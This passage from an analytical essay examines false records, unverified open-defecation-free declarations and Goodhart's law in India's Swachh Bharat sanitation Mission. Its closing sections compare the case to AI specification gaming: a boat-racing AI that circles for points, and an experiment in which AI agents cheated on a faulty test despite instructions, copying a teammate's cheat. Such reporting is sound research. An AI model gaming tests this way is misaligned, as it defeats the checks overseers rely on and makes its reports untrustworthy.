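The worst false records were in Bihar. In May and June 2017, CAG's auditors visited 10 villages along the Ganges with local representatives and looked for 381 latrines that officials had reported as built. They found 208, or 55%. In 64 of the 208 households with latrines, some family members did not use them. The auditors found no completed latrines in Banwari Chak, a village with ODF status.

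In Jharkhand, village committees had credited 34 people with 71 latrines, and the auditors said they could not rule out misappropriation. But some records there undercounted latrines. In one comparison, officials had recorded 3,153 latrines in the national database when builders had completed 5,340. So careless bookkeeping probably explains some of the discrepancies. Uttarakhand's records were more accurate. In 16 villages declared open-defecation free, 1,068 of 1,188 listed beneficiaries (90%) had a finished latrine.

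The National Mission for Clean Ganga, which paid for these latrines, replied in August 2017 that every marked village on the river was now ODF. It noted most of the auditors' findings and passed them to the sanitation ministry. On the suspected misappropriation, it said that allotting latrines was not its concern.

It also told the auditors that builders had met the full target of 1,195,678 latrines. Three months earlier, the target had been 1,445,427, and builders had been 285,334 short of it. Cutting the target by 249,749 closed about seven-eighths of that gap and left only 35,585 latrines to build. The cut may have been partly legitimate, since Bihar's target had jumped by 178,057 between March and May, but the auditors received no evidence to justify it.

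Defective latrines were a separate problem. In 22 village councils in Uttar Pradesh, auditors found that 7,041 of 8,152 new latrines (86%) worked. In Kaprada, a subdistrict of Gujarat, 17,423 of the 17,646 latrines built under earlier programmes were defunct, according to CAG's *Panchayats, Rural Housing and Rural Development Department* (2018). The state replied that builders had replaced 2,529 of these by March 2018 and were working on the others.

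The auditor checked 2,695 school latrines and found that about 40% were missing, unfinished or unused. These latrines came under a sister programme and were not among the Mission's household latrines.

### Households off the list

Uttarakhand declared itself ODF on 31 May 2017. Two years earlier, state officials had resurveyed villages and identified another 179,868 households for the baseline list. They sent the names to Delhi in August 2015, after the 30 June deadline, and the central government did not add them. The target therefore stayed at 489,108 latrines, and the state reported building 92% of them by March 2017. CAG's *Social General and Economic Sectors Non PSUs* (2018) puts the figure at 67% once the omitted households are included, and the auditors called the declaration "incorrect".

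The 67% is a share of the households that needed a latrine, not of all households. In the 40 village councils that auditors visited, village heads reported that 1,694 of 41,150 households (4%) had no latrine and were not covered by the Mission. This shortfall is much smaller but still enough to fail the official definition of ODF. The state's project office said it had asked the central government to update the list and was waiting for an answer.

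Some declarations came before even the listed latrines were finished. Almora district in Uttarakhand declared itself ODF on 22 December 2016. Within two weeks, officials released Rs 20 million to build another 5,672 latrines there, which were still unfinished in June 2017.

Gujarat declared all its districts ODF by 2 October 2017. CAG's auditors collected figures from 120 village councils and found that 15,728 of 54,008 households (29%) had no access to any latrine, private or public. The share ranged from 11% in Dang district to 56% in Banaskantha. The auditors said that districts had declared themselves ODF once they met the targets from the 2012 baseline survey, which nobody had updated.

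This evidence is weaker than it looks because the figures run only to March 2017, and builders had another six months before the declaration. In March 2017 the state still had 934,552 listed households to serve, about 12% of its rural families. If the audited villages were typical, serving all those households would have closed less than half of the 29% gap.

A state official replied in March 2018 that Gujarat had met the 2012 target and that corporate donors had paid for latrines for households that were not on the list. He added that inspectors from other districts and the Quality Council of India, an outside agency, had verified the villages, and that all of them were now open-defecation free (ODF). FactChecker reporters later visited 12 villages in four districts and found the ODF claim "obviously untrue", but they had chosen those districts because of the audit's findings.

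### Rajasthan after its declaration

Rajasthan declared its rural areas ODF in March 2018. Exum and colleagues used data from a survey that had visited 147 sample areas across the state four times since 2016, with about 3,700 rural households in each round. In the last round, from March to July 2018, 45.8% of rural households had no latrine and mainly defecated in the open (95% confidence interval 38.4 to 53.2), down from 63.3% in the 2016 round.

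Another 21.7% of rural households had access to a latrine but reported that at least one member regularly defecated in the open. That is 40% of households with a latrine. The paper sometimes describes the 21.7% as a share of households with a latrine, but the results table shows that it is a share of all rural households. Only 32.5% of rural households had a latrine and reported no open defecation.

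Latrine use improved. By the same calculation, the share of rural households with a latrine that had a member who defecated in the open fell from 52% in 2016 to 40% in 2018. RICE found the opposite trend in Rajasthan between 2014 and 2018, but it visited only two districts there, so the statewide survey is the better guide. The statewide survey's question, however, covered defecation at work as well as at home, so a farmer who used the latrine every morning but sometimes went in a distant field could count as regularly defecating in the open.

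### Verification since 2019

Verification lagged behind declarations from early on. By 31 March 2017, West Bengal reported that it had verified all 2,094 of its declared villages along the Ganges. Uttar Pradesh, Uttarakhand and Bihar had together verified 312 of 1,515, and Bihar had verified none. CAG's auditors held that states had to complete both rounds of verification before declaring a village ODF, although the ministry had told states that verification was not a precondition.

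The Mission's second phase introduced a broader status, "ODF Plus". Its highest grade, "Model", requires a village to remain ODF, manage solid and liquid waste, and look clean. Salve reports from government data, in *11 years later, Swachh Bharat progress mired in weak verification*, that 480,412 of 586,944 villages (82%) had declared themselves Model by 1 October 2025. Of these, 103,627 (22%) had never been verified, and 89% had not completed the second round of verification. The rules call for verification within 90 days of a declaration.

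The backlog varied between states. Kerala had verified 98% of its Model villages and Chhattisgarh 97%, but Jharkhand had verified 27% and Himachal Pradesh 25%. Anjor Bhasker of Azim Premji University told Salve that many villages had made their declarations recently and that others might need time to fix problems found in the first round. He added that state officials can carry out the verification in rural areas, which gives them little incentive to report failures in their own work. The names of the verifying organisations and their detailed findings are not readily available to the public.

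## What does the case show about pursuing a measurable proxy?

Some of the Mission's measures remained more reliable than others after they became targets. Latrine ownership was still a fair guide to behaviour, but recorded coverage rose well above actual ownership, and ODF status became a poor guide to both ownership and behaviour.

### Goodhart's law and the multitask argument

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, thinks the social scientist Donald Campbell noticed the problem before Goodhart did.

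*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure under the law, and each has a possible counterpart in the Mission.

| Variant | How the proxy fails | Possible counterpart in the Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy tracks the goal imperfectly, so choosing the highest scorers also selects for error | The villages with the best records include those with the most inflated records |
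| Extremal | The proxy reaches levels at which the old relationship no longer holds | The last households to get a latrine are the least willing to use it |
| Causal | The proxy and the goal go together, but raising the proxy does not bring about the goal | People who want to stop using the fields build latrines, but a latrine does not create that wish |
| Adversarial | People who gain from the proxy manipulate it | Officials report latrines that nobody built |

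Only the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law requires anyone to cheat. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates another, the regressional variant, with a basketball team that picks players by height alone. Tall people tend to play better, but the tallest are rarely the best players.

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a related argument about work that nobody measures. Suppose an official can spend an hour getting a latrine built, which earns credit with superiors, or persuading a family to use the one it has, which earns none. A larger reward for each latrine makes the official work harder, but it also draws hours away from persuasion. If the employer cares enough about persuasion, a weak reward for building can produce better results than a strong one. The argument assumes that the two tasks compete for time, as they did for the coordinator in Madhya Pradesh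 who gave up on motivating people in order to meet a construction target.

### How each measure held up

In RICE's four states, latrine ownership remained connected with behaviour as officials pushed it up, contrary to what Goodhart's law, taken literally, would predict. Among people with a latrine at home, 23% defecated in the open both before the Mission and near its end. Each extra percentage point of ownership went with roughly three-quarters of a percentage point less open defecation.

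The new latrines may even have done better than RICE's researchers expected. *What Do We Learn about the Swacch Bharat Mission* (Spears, Franz and Coffey, 2021) gives the 2014 forecast as 51% open defecation if every household had a latrine, higher than the "over 40%" that Gupta and colleagues cite. By 2018 the rate was already below 51%, though many households still had no latrine. It would fall to 23% if those households got latrines and used them as existing owners did, but that is optimistic because they may be less willing to use them.

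The link may also have weakened since. The magazine Frontline reports that a September 2023 World Bank paper found that latrine use in rural India had declined from 2018–19 onwards, especially among Scheduled Castes and Tribes. The bank withdrew the paper that December, citing "technical and procedural issues", so the paper is weak evidence.

Recorded coverage fared worse. In late 2018 the official figure for Bihar was 91%, while RICE found latrines in about half of households. Gaming explains only part of such gaps. Curtis (2019), in *Explaining the outcomes of the 'Clean India' campaign*, interviewed 17 people involved in the Mission, who blamed incentives to over-report but also an inaccurate baseline and omitted households. The gap was much smaller, at 12 percentage points, in the Jharkhand villages that Novotný and colleagues studied.

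Open-defecation-free (ODF) status became a poor indicator of whether people had stopped defecating in the open. When RICE surveyed Rajasthan and Bihar in 2018, Rajasthan had already declared itself ODF and Bihar had not, yet 53% of people in Rajasthan defecated in the open, compared with 60% in Bihar. The statewide survey by Exum and colleagues confirms that open defecation was still widespread in Rajasthan.

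As defined, ODF was the best of the three measures, because it required every member of every household to use a latrine, which is far closer to the goal than a count of latrines. Manheim separates two problems in designing a metric: choosing one that is close to the real goal, and stopping the people it rewards from gaming it. The ministry made much progress on the first problem but did little about the second. Local officials declared villages ODF, their superiors judged them by the number of declarations, and the state could check the declarations itself. A district could become ODF on the basis of a signed sentence, which is weaker evidence of latrine use than a photograph is of a latrine. Manheim suggests secrecy and randomisation as defences against gaming. Surprise visits at dawn would have served that purpose, but the ministry recommended them without requiring them.

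### An experiment on self-reported data

An experiment in the southern state of Telangana shows what can happen when officials supply the data used to judge them. For *The Promises and Pitfalls of Monitoring Bureaucrat Performance*, Arun, Brownstone and colleagues (2023) worked with the state government on a phone app in which village secretaries, the officials who run village councils, reported on their own work. As in the Mission, the app relied on photographs and location tags to discourage false reports. The app converted the reports into a score out of 100, with 40 points for clean roads, drains and public institutions. The researchers randomly chose 75% of secretaries to see a monthly scorecard with their score, their rank in the district and the names of the top 20.

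Secretaries who received scorecards reported scores 0.07 standard deviations higher. Their supervisors and visiting state inspectors, who assessed the same villages, recorded no improvement. The share of secretaries who rated themselves 25% above their supervisor's assessment rose by 2.3 percentage points. Villagers' overall opinion of services did not change, but they gave better ratings to services that counted heavily toward the score and worse ratings to those that counted little, which is consistent with Holmström and Milgrom's argument.

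These effects are small, and the experiment covered general village duties after the Mission had ended. But the secretaries were also under little pressure. The law barred the state from using the outside inspectors' data to decide who got a permanent job, and nobody threatened to dismiss a secretary over a scorecard. Officials in the Mission often had much more to lose from a low number. Arun and colleagues also found that secretaries differed. Their model predicts that some work better in response to a scorecard while others misreport, so an average can hide both responses.

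### What unreachable targets do to information

Coffey and Spears, the directors of RICE, made a similar argument about the whole Mission when it reached its deadline. They think ending open defecation in five years was never realistic, and that when a powerful leader sets an implausible target, officials have a reason to distort the information the state uses to govern. Anyone could drive an hour from Bhopal, the capital of Madhya Pradesh, and find open defecation, but most people would instead consult the official statistics, which reported complete success. If the government believes those statistics, it doesn't know where to send help.

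Coffey and Spears add that an extreme goal makes extreme methods seem legitimate, and that the harm falls on people who are already disadvantaged. Their article opens with the killing of two Dalit children in Madhya Pradesh, reportedly for defecating in the open, in a village with open-defecation-free (ODF) status. The children's father said the family had never received a latrine. Coffey and Spears accept that no evidence can settle whether the Mission contributed to the crime.

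In its reply, which appears in full in ThePrint's *Modi govt's Swachh Bharat achieved one thing*, the ministry accuses "perennial critics" of ignoring NARSS, which it says found 96.5% toilet usage. It rejects the charge that the Mission encouraged humiliation, but does not discuss whether the deadline gave officials a reason to misreport.

Fear of punishment may also have distorted independent surveys by leading people to hide open defecation. Sangita Vyas told Frontline that, using a model of measurement error, she estimates that about half of rural households still defecated in the open after the Mission, well above the National Family Health Survey's figure. Her estimate depends on the model and is higher than most others. If she is right, coercion weakened the survey evidence that could have exposed the false declarations.

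### The case for the targets

Curtis makes the best case for having a deadline. She interviewed people in Delhi and four states between May and July 2018, and they described officials who had seen earlier campaigns fail and did not expect this one to succeed. The ministry began with 100 districts where it hoped for early success, and gave their chief administrators direct access to its leaders. It placed 500 young professionals in the districts. Administrators reported their figures by video conference, and those who did well received awards, some from Modi. A public dashboard showed each district's progress. One interviewee said that under a ten-year plan officials would have done nothing for seven years and then asked for an extension.

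Curtis acknowledges that the strategy "undoubtedly led to inflated claims", and she found that some administrators neglected other work to concentrate on latrines. She nonetheless thinks it unfair to condemn a government for missing an aspirational target if the target helped it achieve more. Her evidence is better at explaining officials' enthusiasm than the programme's results. She had occasionally advised the ministry, recognises that her interviewees may have given polite answers, and spoke to nobody in the villages.

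Surveys do show that open defecation declined faster under the Mission. Vyas and Gupta estimate that it fell by 6 to 9 percentage points a year in the four northern states after 2015–16, several times the earlier rate. Spears and colleagues estimate from partial data that the share of households across India with improved sanitation rose by 4 to 5 percentage points a year, compared with about 1 point in other countries that had started with poor sanitation. This is good evidence that the Mission worked, but weaker evidence that the targets helped, because the government raised the subsidy and sent more staff at the same time, and no group of districts got the money without the deadline.

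The most ambitious claim is that the Mission reduced infant deaths. In *Toilet construction under the Swachh Bharat Mission and infant mortality in India*, Chakrabarti, Gune and colleagues (2024) used births from 2011 to 2020 in 640 districts to test whether infant deaths fell more where and when officials reported more latrines. They compared each district with itself over time and removed changes common to all districts. In years when the Mission built latrines for more than 30% of a district's households, there were 5.3 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 births than the model predicts without construction. The researchers suggest that the Mission may have averted 60,000 to 70,000 infant deaths a year.

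That total comes from a different estimate of 0.9 fewer deaths per 1,000 births for every additional 10% of households with a new latrine. *Comprehensive sanitation in India*, from IFPRI, the food policy institute where two of the researchers work, converts this into 67,235 deaths a year. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.9 fewer deaths to 0.2 more, so the data are compatible with no effect. The study also takes its latrine counts from the ministry's own database and has no data on whether people used them. Reductions in diarrhoea, the most obvious way latrines would save lives, were not statistically significant where construction was heaviest.

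Nikhil Srivastav, formerly of RICE, told Frontline that about 70% of infant deaths occur in the first month, mostly from causes such as premature birth that have little to do with faeces. The average district had 38 infant deaths per 1,000 births before the Mission, so only about 11 would have come after the first month. Preventing 5.3 of those would cut them by nearly half, which seems a lot for latrines alone. The economist Jean Drèze found it plausible that latrines had reduced deaths but thought the estimates "a little rosy".

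When Chakrabarti and colleagues assigned the Mission's construction figures to the years before it began, the association disappeared, which suggests that the districts were not already on different paths. But antenatal care improved alongside construction, and the researchers state that they cannot interpret their findings as causal.

Evidence on children's height suggests a smaller benefit. Vera and Vyas find that the average rural child's height rose by a fifth of a standard deviation between 2015–16 and 2019–21, and that reduced exposure to open defecation accounts for about a fifth of that gain.

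### Comparison with AI

AI researchers use the term "specification gaming" for when a system satisfies the objective its designers wrote down but not the one they had in mind. In a well-known example, an AI playing a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. The ODF official in Uttar Pradesh who cared only about "what is on paper" did something similar.

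Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), give the idea a formal definition. Let P(a) be the score that a course of action *a* earns on the proxy, and T(a) its score on the true objective. The proxy is hackable if there are two available courses of action, *a* and *b*, for which:

P(b) > P(a) and T(b) < T(a)

In a village that needs 60 latrines, one official could build 50 and report 50, while another could build 40 and report 60. If families use the latrines at the same rate in both cases, the second official records higher coverage even though more people defecate in the open. Recorded coverage is therefore hackable. This condition is easy to meet, since Skalse and colleagues prove that almost every proxy is hackable if the agent can choose among all possible courses of action.

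Open defecation fell after 2014, so officials' pursuit of the proxy did not leave things worse than they were that year. The result may still have been worse than a slower programme with the same money and more persuasion would have achieved, but nobody ran that programme. A false database entry raises the proxy but does not set back the true objective, unless the money would otherwise have built a latrine. If the true objective includes people's freedom from threats, the households that officials coerced lost something even where the latrine was real.

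*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing up a measure eventually stops helping, from a strong form, in which the highest scores go with worse outcomes. The four states in RICE's data show no sign of the strong form, since Bihar had the lowest recorded coverage and also the most open defecation. But four states are too few to establish whether the strong form applies.

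A recent experiment with AI agents offers a closer parallel to the officials' situation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade cheating, and agents could report the fault instead. Among agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the fault every time. Cheating still spread when a reviewer caught it. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so the cheats agents saw in the record were nearly always marked as rejected, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw one copied it.

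Village officials also faced a test that many could not pass honestly by the deadline, and they could see the state accepting declarations from villages that had not finished the work. Vaid argues that the agents behaved as they did partly because they took such acceptance as permission. This could plausibly explain the officials' behaviour too, but no one has tested whether they copied their neighbours.

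Sanitation researchers disagree about what the Mission teaches about targets. Curtis recommends its methods to other governments, while Coffey and Spears treat it as a warning. *Sanitation policy in India* (2022) argues that the government chose the wrong goals, favouring private facilities over services with more public value. The Sanitation Learning Hub commissioned case studies of India and Nepal on how targets and reporting can improve a campaign. Skalse and colleagues take their examples from elsewhere, including universities that reject the best applicants to look selective.

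The comparison with AI has important limits. The boat had one reward, but the Mission depended on thousands of people who wanted different things: a coordinator to keep a temporary job, a contractor to be paid, an administrator to win an award. Many of them knew well what the Mission was for, and better instructions would not have changed what they stood to gain.

The officials' superiors often wanted the good number too. One of Curtis's interviewees said that "good sanitation is good politics", and a politician can gain from falsely declaring an area free of open defecation, at least until someone checks. A state government that verifies its own villages may therefore prefer not to find the flaw in its measure. Designers of AI systems usually do want to find it, because they gain nothing from a program that, for example, steers a game boat in circles to score points.

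Officials could also raise their numbers by threatening people who were not part of the bargain, for example with the loss of their food rations. The agents in Vaid's experiment could not do this because they could only write code.
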